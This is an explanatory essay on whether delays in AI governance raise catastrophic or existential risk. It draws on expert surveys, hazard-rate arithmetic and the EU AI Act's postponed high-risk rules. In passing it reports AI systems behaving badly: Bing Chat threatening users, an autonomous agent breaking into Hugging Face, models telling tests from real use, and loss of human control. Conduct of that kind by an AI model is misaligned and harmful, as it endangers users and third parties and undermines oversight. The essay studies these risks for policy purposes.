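# Does delay in AI governance raise catastrophic or existential risk?

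## What delay in AI governance means and how it could change risk

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, inspections and company practices people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it arrives late, and some of it does not exist yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey written for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. It is not obvious whether this delay makes a catastrophe more likely, because people are unprotected until a rule is in place, but a rule made early can be the wrong one. The word "delay" also covers two quite different things.

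### Late rules and late models

Governance delay is the time between when a rule, standard or safeguard could reasonably have taken effect and when it does. Development delay is a later arrival of more capable AI, whether caused by rules, an agreement or chance.

Suppose a law requiring outside testers to examine every new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) before release could take effect in January, but it takes effect a year later. A model released in June of the first year reaches the public untested. Governance has been delayed by twelve months, while development has not been delayed. Now suppose the law takes effect on time, and the developer trains the model six months late to leave room for the tests. The model is tested and comes out in December, so development has been delayed by six months and governance has not been delayed.

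The effect of a delay in governance depends on how fast AI progresses. A testing law that is a year late may miss nothing if progress stalls that year, but it misses several generations of models if progress speeds up.

The word "reasonably" in the definition also matters because governments need time to prepare. In their essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable is already late. For the same reason, measuring delay from the first warning overstates it, because no agency could have enforced the law on that day.

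### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, though studies set different thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives as examples more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so a large enough financial crash would qualify even if no one died. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes catastrophic harm as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order.

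Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*, covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) narrows this to humanity, as most writing on AI does. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* sorts harms by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover or at least cope. It classes an existential catastrophe as global and terminal, unlike a thinning ozone layer, which is global but endurable.

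*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why evidence of catastrophic risk does not establish existential risk. For a disaster to end in extinction or irreversible collapse, the harm must spread widely, attempts to stop it must fail, and then survival and recovery must fail as well. Each step needs its own argument. People live in many places under different conditions, and a financial collapse, a communications failure or a regional war would not kill everyone. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent, estimating the chance of extinction would also require an estimate of how likely recovery is to fail.

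A good record of avoiding disasters could also be poor evidence that existential risk is low. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it, as an existential outcome. This could happen gradually, as institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems, without any event that kills a million people.

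### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, is the classic account of why rules for technology come late. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are visible, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed the design, but nobody could foresee the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol, and by the time everyone could see them, change was hard.

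History does not support a literal reading of the dilemma, which implies that society can never control a technology in time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that advocates of control often lose at first and then catch up. Countries reduced pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest instance of the dilemma, has done far better than its critics expected. The article gives zero projected deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island. For Chernobyl, it gives about 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer. It attributes nuclear power's record to redundant layers of safety equipment and the small number of competent organisations that run the plants.

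However, catching up counts as success only where the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible loss. The article also lists the kinds of risk that regulators have handled worst: those with newly identified causes, those that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and those that come from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI fits the last description rather well, so the car is a weaker precedent than it seems. But few companies can train a frontier model, and in that respect AI is more like nuclear power than driving.

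Bengio and colleagues describe a newer form of the problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, whereas Collingridge's early regulator merely lacks a justification for acting. Those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), already used the term for decisions that governments must take without a large body of scientific evidence.

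Waiting does not by itself solve the problems that limit the evidence. Pre-release tests are poor predictors of how models behave in real use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers also have a good deal of unpublished information about their training data and internal tests.

### How governance delay could raise risk

The most obvious way delay can raise risk is by lengthening the time in which a harm can happen without the safeguard that would have prevented it. Some of that risk remains after the delay ends. For example, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so a rule on releases that comes a year late would not undo that year's releases.

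Entrenchment is a slower process, in which a technology becomes so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Most of these apply to AI data centres, in which developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners who fear a shortage build for high demand, and consumers then adjust to the ample supply and produce that demand. Something similar could happen with computing power. Firms and users that depend on a technology also acquire an interest in keeping it as it is, so a late rule has to overcome their opposition.

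Competition can become entrenched before any rule exists. A company that holds back a model for further testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and Bengio and colleagues see the same trade-off between countries. A common rule would ease this trade-off by imposing the same wait on everyone it covers. But the longer companies and governments plan around speed, the more each stands to lose by accepting such a rule. Genus and Stirling, drawing on Collingridge's work, add that rivals come to compete over who can move fastest along one path of development and stop looking for others. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is in AI.

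Lastly, delay can leave the rest of society unprepared. Safeguards on AI models will sometimes fail, and the consequences will then depend on how well critical infrastructure copes. This infrastructure includes systems such as power, payments, hospitals and communications, whose failure endangers many people. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of AI models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. This makes possible a common-mode failure, in which many organisations fail at once because they share a component or supplier. Standards for backups, spare capacity and replacing weak software are meant to limit such failures, and delaying them leaves existing weaknesses in place. An ordinary software fault could cause such a failure even if no AI system escapes human control.

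### How governance delay could lower risk

The best argument for waiting is that people learn in the meantime. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) puts a value on this learning in a small climate exercise. A planner chooses a level of emission cuts, μ, to minimise θμ² + αS(1 − μ). The first term is the cost of cutting, and the second is the remaining damage, which grows with S, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. A planner who acts now must use an average estimate of S, while one who waits can use a measurement. The expected saving from waiting is α²/(4θ) times the variance of the revised estimate, so waiting is worth more when new evidence is likely to move the estimate further. But waiting also carries a penalty for irreversible damage, and if that penalty is large enough, acting now is better. Waiting can be optimal when learning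 is fast and the climate changes slowly, whereas slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action. AI looks more like the second case in Bengio and colleagues' account.

The effect of delay also depends on whether development or regulation is delayed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time at a given scale. In their model, a firm can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. This favors delaying development, because holding the level down for a while has an option value: bad news may arrive while it is still possible to stop. If a regulator instead postpones a rule while the firm keeps scaling up, the regulator learns by doing, and some of the problems it discovers may be irreversible.

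Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence about AI's risks makes that evidence harder to get. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to put off regulation. However, the people they criticise mainly want strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal rules. One can accept that standard for a costly prohibition and still want a duty to report accidents now, since the reports could provide some of the missing evidence.

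Delay can also keep a country from adopting bad rules that are hard to remove. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Compute thresholds, which apply a law to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, may become obsolete too. Developers now also improve models by using more computation while the model works on an answer, and a training threshold does not count that. Winter and Bullock also suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept dirtier fuels in use and so contributed to hundreds of thousands of early deaths. The size of that effect is debatable, but coal was certainly dangerous. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives an estimate of 13,200 American deaths from coal-fired power in 2010 alone. Winter and Bullock would hold back detailed restrictions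 but immediately spend heavily on expertise, information and legal powers, so that a government can act quickly if it has to.

Safeguards may also become cheaper during a delay, or companies may adopt them voluntarily. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well such measures work. In pollution control, long arguments over feasibility helped produce better and cheaper methods, although the prospect of regulation was presumably part of the reason engineers kept working on them. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a dangerous technology can become safe at some rate over time. They assume that this rate falls, or at best stays level, as the technology grows, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. If they are right,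 a year of waiting improves safety less when the technology spreads throughout that year.

### Adding up risk over time

Comparing these effects requires a way to count danger over time. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies it to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. (Gan also separates the hazard of running a model from that of building a stronger one, which matters for proposals to slow AI down.)

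Hazards add up. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the total, H, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is

1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. The answer is a little below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months went well. For small totals the difference hardly matters. For large ones it does: H can grow without limit, while a probability cannot pass 100 percent.

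Suppose a safeguard would cut the hazard from 0.01 to 0.005 a month. If it is in force all year, H is 0.06 and the probability is about 6 percent. If it arrives a year late, H for that year is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. The delay adds 0.06 to H, which is the lost monthly reduction times the number of months. Delay adds nothing if the safeguard has no effect, and it lowers H if the rule would have raised the hazard, for example by driving development somewhere less careful.

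The same addition to H raises the probability of catastrophe by less when that probability is already high. If H starts at 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, adding 0.06 raises the chance only to about 76.5 percent. The hazard may also rise as models become more capable, in which case a month of delay would add more to H later than it does now.

All these inputs are illustrative. Experts' probabilities of catastrophe with and without new safeguards are judgements, and Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

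### Four questions to ask of any delay

Whether delay raises or lowers risk depends on the case, so anyone who claims that a particular delay raised the risk of catastrophe has to answer four questions.

1. What was delayed?
2. What would have happened otherwise?
3. How large could the harm be?
4. Could it be undone?

A claim about delay should specify what was delayed, whether a rule, a standard, a safeguard or a model, and when it could reasonably have arrived. Postponing a duty to report accidents exposes people to different risks than postponing a ban on a kind of weapon.

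It is usually hardest to establish what would have happened otherwise. A company might have installed the safeguard without a law, or a law passed on time might have had no inspectors to enforce it. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which measures would work because this remains uncertain. In the arithmetic above, a measure's effect is the difference between 0.01 and 0.005, but the real difference may be close to zero.

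Whether a case bears on catastrophic risk depends on the size of the harm. A failure that costs billions and kills dozens is serious, but it is several orders of magnitude short of a million deaths, so it is relevant only if there is a credible path from it to harm on that scale.

Delay bears on existential risk only if the resulting harm could not be undone. Reversibility also affects how useful a late rule is. A late rule can help prevent a repeat of harm that people recover from, as when a hospital installs backups after losing its computers, but it would come too late after a permanent loss of control.

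## What experts expect with and without new safeguards

How much risk a delay adds depends on the risk with a safeguard in force and the risk without it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts mentioned above, estimates both for a long list of dangers. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct a misreading or change their minds without having to defer to a famous colleague.

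The researchers, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. Each participant rated only those of the 24 risks in which they claimed expertise, so 163 people rated the opacity of AI systems and only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

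Besides the million deaths or $100 billion in losses mentioned earlier, the catastrophic level includes intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching it. The table shows five of these.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts in the field |
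|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals of their own. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people's deliberate use of AI as a tool. "Misalignment" means an AI system acts against human goals or values, especially those of its designers or users. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

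The experts expected pragmatic efforts to help with every risk but leave much of the danger in place. Environmental harm stayed at 12 percent and inequality and unemployment at 11, and no risk fell below 5 percent. Average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. Such an even drop across very different dangers suggests that many participants applied a general discount for "safeguards" without considering what could be done about each one. The researchers add that the highest figures also had the most room to fall.

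Participants also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing, scored 4 to 5 out of 5 for disinformation and loss of privacy. National security scored in the same range for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and finance scored similarly for fraud, security flaws in AI systems and AI failures. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

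These ratings concern harm from AI, so they reveal little about a hospital that loses its computers to an ordinary software fault. They are no help with power grids either, because the study grouped utilities with shops and transport. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI enters systems that critical decisions depend on, which is one of the conditions for a common-mode failure.

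### The cost of a one-year delay

Nobody asked the experts about delay, so the following is only an illustration. It uses the figures for dangerous capabilities and assumes that the safeguards could take effect on the first day of the five years but arrive a year late. Reversing the hazard formula from the previous section converts a probability p over the whole period into a total hazard H = −ln(1 − p).

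1. Without safeguards, H = −ln(1 − 0.215) = 0.242, which is 0.0484 a year if the hazard is constant.
2. With safeguards, H = −ln(1 − 0.12) = 0.128, or 0.0256 a year.
3. One year without safeguards and four years with them give H = 0.0484 + 4 × 0.0256 = 0.151.
4. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.151) ≈ 0.14.

The delay raises the five-year risk from 12 percent to about 14 percent, and each further year of delay adds about two percentage points. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar conversion to derive an annual rate of extra danger from forecasts of pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

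Because AI systems are becoming more capable, the hazard may grow over time rather than stay constant. If it doubles every year and the five-year totals stay the same, the first year accounts for only 1/31 of the total and the last year for 16/31. Losing the safeguards for the first year then raises the risk only from 12 percent to about 12.3 percent.

But few safeguards could work that soon, because governments need years to prepare them. If the safeguards could start in the fifth year at the earliest, the five-year risk is 16.7 percent when they start on time and 21.5 percent when they start a year late, so the same length of delay now adds nearly five percentage points. When the hazard is rising, postponing preparations can therefore raise the risk considerably even if the present danger is small, because the protection is missing in a later and more dangerous year.

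Forecasts differ on whether the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is rising. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives estimates by four frontier AI models of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. Their median was 0.01 percent within twelve months, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 and 6 percent by 2050. Taken at face value, these estimates put the yearly risk in the last three years of the decade at roughly ten times that of the first twelve months, or more, though rounding makes the ratio imprecise. The institute's panel of human experts gave 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, which implies an almost level yearly risk.

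The human experts expected the risk to depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is partly because fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe on that scale could happen. If they are right, the harm from delaying governance includes the harm from the smaller disasters that prompt those laws.

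### How the threshold affects the figures

The Delphi panel's 21.5 percent is about seventy times the 0.3 percent that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, and much of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe. The Delphi definition equates a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The institute's newer forecasts equate 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would equate to $2.2 trillion, 22 times the Delphi threshold. The Delphi researchers first set their threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

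The Delphi question did not require a single event either. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, published the wording, which asks how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" a risk over five years, so losses could add up. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion in five years, though AI accounts for only part of them. The instructions also told experts to use the highest severity level if a risk could cause several of the ten kinds of harm. An expert could therefore put points on "catastrophic" because they expected a global loss of privacy, or a blackout across several countries, without expecting a million deaths.

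In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031, although multiplying medians is a rough method. On this panel's figures, the chance that AI kills a million people in one event by about 2030 should lie between 0.3 and 16 percent, because an event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills a million people, and an event that kills a million also kills at least 50.

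That range is very wide, but even its top is below the Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi estimate is presumably higher because it includes cumulative and intangible harms, and perhaps also because the panelists were more worried.

Earlier forecasting tournaments also used the strict threshold of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study cites their estimates that AI has a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of causing that many deaths by 2030. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests) were at the bottom of that range in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Delphi study's own results still don't give an estimate of existential risk, because its top level includes both a million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence.

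Delay adds less risk when the starting risk is lower. Suppose the risk over five years is 0.3 percent and safeguards remove about 47 percent of the hazard, as in the worked example. A one-year delay then adds roughly 0.03 of a percentage point. If the disaster would kill 800 million people, that is still more than 200,000 expected deaths. But at probabilities this small, the estimate is very sensitive to errors that nobody could detect, such as the difference between 0.3 and 0.1 percent.

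### What the participants had in mind

Even with a better threshold, the difference between the two Delphi scenarios would be hard to interpret, because the study did not define the mitigations. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people on a number whose meaning even experts could not judge. But one participant may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing system with inspectors. The scenario also includes efforts by both companies and governments, so the fall from 21.5 to 12 percent is not the effect of legislation alone. A delay that held up only the laws would probably raise the risk by less than two points.

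Business as usual is also ambiguous. It excludes additional safeguards, but participants had to decide for themselves whether existing practice includes a law that a parliament has passed but not yet applied. Experts also may not expect business as usual to continue. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance by 2030. If governments are likely to act anyway, comparing any one delayed law with five years of inaction overstates what that law would have achieved.

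Neither scenario includes a delay, and the experts were not asked which safeguards would work, so the worked example assumes that late safeguards are as effective as early ones. If companies and users are entrenched by the time a rule arrives, it will probably do less, and the example's figure of two points would be too low.

The researchers invited people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, contacted professional networks and let experts nominate themselves, so the panel was not a random sample. In the two channels where they could track responses, 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. Only nine participants reported working at a frontier AI company. People who worry about AI may be more willing to complete three survey rounds on its dangers, and those who specialise in a particular danger may rate it higher. The researchers note that specialists tend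 to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

On the other hand, the Delphi answers date from late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that the institute's panellists raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026, so a new round might well produce higher numbers.

Adding the 24 risks together would not give the overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. But the researchers did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. A bioweapon made with AI's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and MIT Sloan describes competitive dynamics as a condition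 that can intensify other risks. If all the catastrophes were the same event under different names, the overall probability might be little higher than that of the most likely single risk.

### A forecast with named safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, avoids the problem of undefined mitigations. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This threshold is a tenth of the Delphi study's million deaths, but it counts only deaths. The participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios about what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might become able to do.

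The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25 percent in a separate scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent when the experts assumed that two sets of measures were both in place. The first required developers to keep the parameters of frontier models private and to guard against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The second legally required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

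These are annual figures, so in the influenza scenario each year without the safeguards adds 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. The actual increase could be larger if a developer releases a capable open-weight model during the delay.

The estimate applies only if AI has reached that level. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By this measure, experts who thought they had five years to put safeguards in place had none. But a good score on a troubleshooting test does not establish that half of non-experts could make influenza, and the experts estimated the effect of safeguards only for scenarios of that second kind. Subtracting 0.4 from 1.5 therefore does not show how much risk delay currently adds.

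It is also hard to know whether 1.25 percent is roughly right. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. The generalist forecasters gave results similar to the biologists' in the capability scenarios, which is mildly reassuring, but both groups could be wrong in the same direction. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered using AI models to supplement human panels. That would not solve the problem by itself, because there is little ground truth for checking the estimates of either the models or the panels.

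The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of weekly forecasts by frontier AI models, covering human-caused epidemics and other harms. These forecasts do not directly update the 2025 study, because an event can now reach the threshold through illness or economic damage as well as deaths.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is not yet clear how well they handle conditional ones. Questions about delay are conditional, such as how much more likely an epidemic is if a screening law takes effect in 2028 instead of 2027. The institute has started to ask its models about policy scenarios and describes the results as preliminary.

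## The European Union's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI

The European Union is an unusually clear case of governance delay, because its legislation sets both the original start date for the rules and the new one. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates most AI systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or that keep a power supply safe. Many of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but on July 27 an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them.

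### What the Omnibus postponed

The AI Act identifies high-risk systems through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by those laws is generally high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postpones the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for Annex I products by 12 months, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

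| Sector | High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Digital infrastructure | Safety components in running critical digital infrastructure | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Credit | Systems that rate people's creditworthiness | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
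| Insurance | Systems that assess risk and set prices for people's life and health insurance | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Emergency services | Systems that rank emergency calls or patients by urgency | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Medical devices | AI in devices that need an independent assessment | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Once the duties apply, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, and build in logging and human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

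The entries are narrower than the names of the sectors suggest. The credit rules protect people from unfair refusals, but they do not cover a bank's payment software, and they exempt AI that detects fraud. For infrastructure, the European Union lists systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres as examples of safety components. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Applying the duties on time would therefore have done little for a hospital locked out of its computers by attackers, or for a power grid with a fault in its ordinary software.

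Some of the changes are permanent. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI meant solely to improve performance or convenience no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger people or property. AI in machinery moves from the main regime to the separate law on machine safety. The Commission, the Union's executive, must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2, 2028.

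The European Union excluded AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes when it adopted the Act, so the Omnibus had no duties on autonomous weapons to postpone.

### Systems that reach the market before the rules

For some systems, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The 2024 Act also included this exemption, but a later start lets more systems qualify. A lender could launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and keep using it for years without meeting the new requirements. The European Union also clarifies that once one unit is on the market, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model.

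The change is larger for medical devices. The 2024 Act exempted only systems on the market before August 2, 2026, a year before the duties for products were due to begin. The exemption now covers systems on the market before the duties begin in August 2028, which adds two years of new devices although the duties were delayed by only one year. Even exempt systems must comply by August 2, 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

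The effect of the exemption depends on how often providers redesign their systems. Most AI software changes frequently, and regulators could treat a new underlying model as a significant change. But the exemption also gives providers a reason to delay redesigns, including ones that would make their systems safer. This is a small example of entrenchment when the systems are in equipment that hospitals or utilities keep for a decade.

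### The duties on frontier models kept their dates

The National Law Review warns companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation. The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whose duties took effect on schedule on August 2, 2025. All providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

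Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The European Union presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They overlap with the risks that the Delphi panel rated among the most likely to lead to catastrophe.

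Under the 2024 Act, however, nobody could enforce these duties for the first year, and the Omnibus did not extend this gap. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

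An incident in July 2026 showed why that year might matter. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of it from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Earlier enforcement might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have let the Commission compel answers about it immediately.

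Staffing may now limit enforcement more than the law does. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the Union's 2027 budget. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but doesn't specify an amount. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since a few dozen people cannot examine every model in depth.

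### Missing standards and missing authorities

The European Union says it postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. In its view, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without making the duties effective.

The standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a harmonised standard would spell out how to measure and document that. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management,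 appeared in October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline. The rest are still in development.

National governments were also slow. They had until August 2, 2025 to notify the Commission of a single contact point for supervision, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Act's enforcement.

A company can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard, so the lack of standards did not make a postponement unavoidable. The duties on general-purpose models apply without such standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission has not requested any for these models and relies on a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has not. But a few large developers can work out with the AI Office what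 the law requires of them. A small firm that makes one diagnostic tool does not have that access, and its national authority may not exist yet.

In August 2026, many of the high-risk duties would have had nobody to enforce them, so the Omnibus itself probably took away less than 16 months of protection. The earlier failures to write the standards and appoint the authorities took away more, since companies that had the standards by April 2025 would have had over a year to prepare.

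### Objections to the postponement

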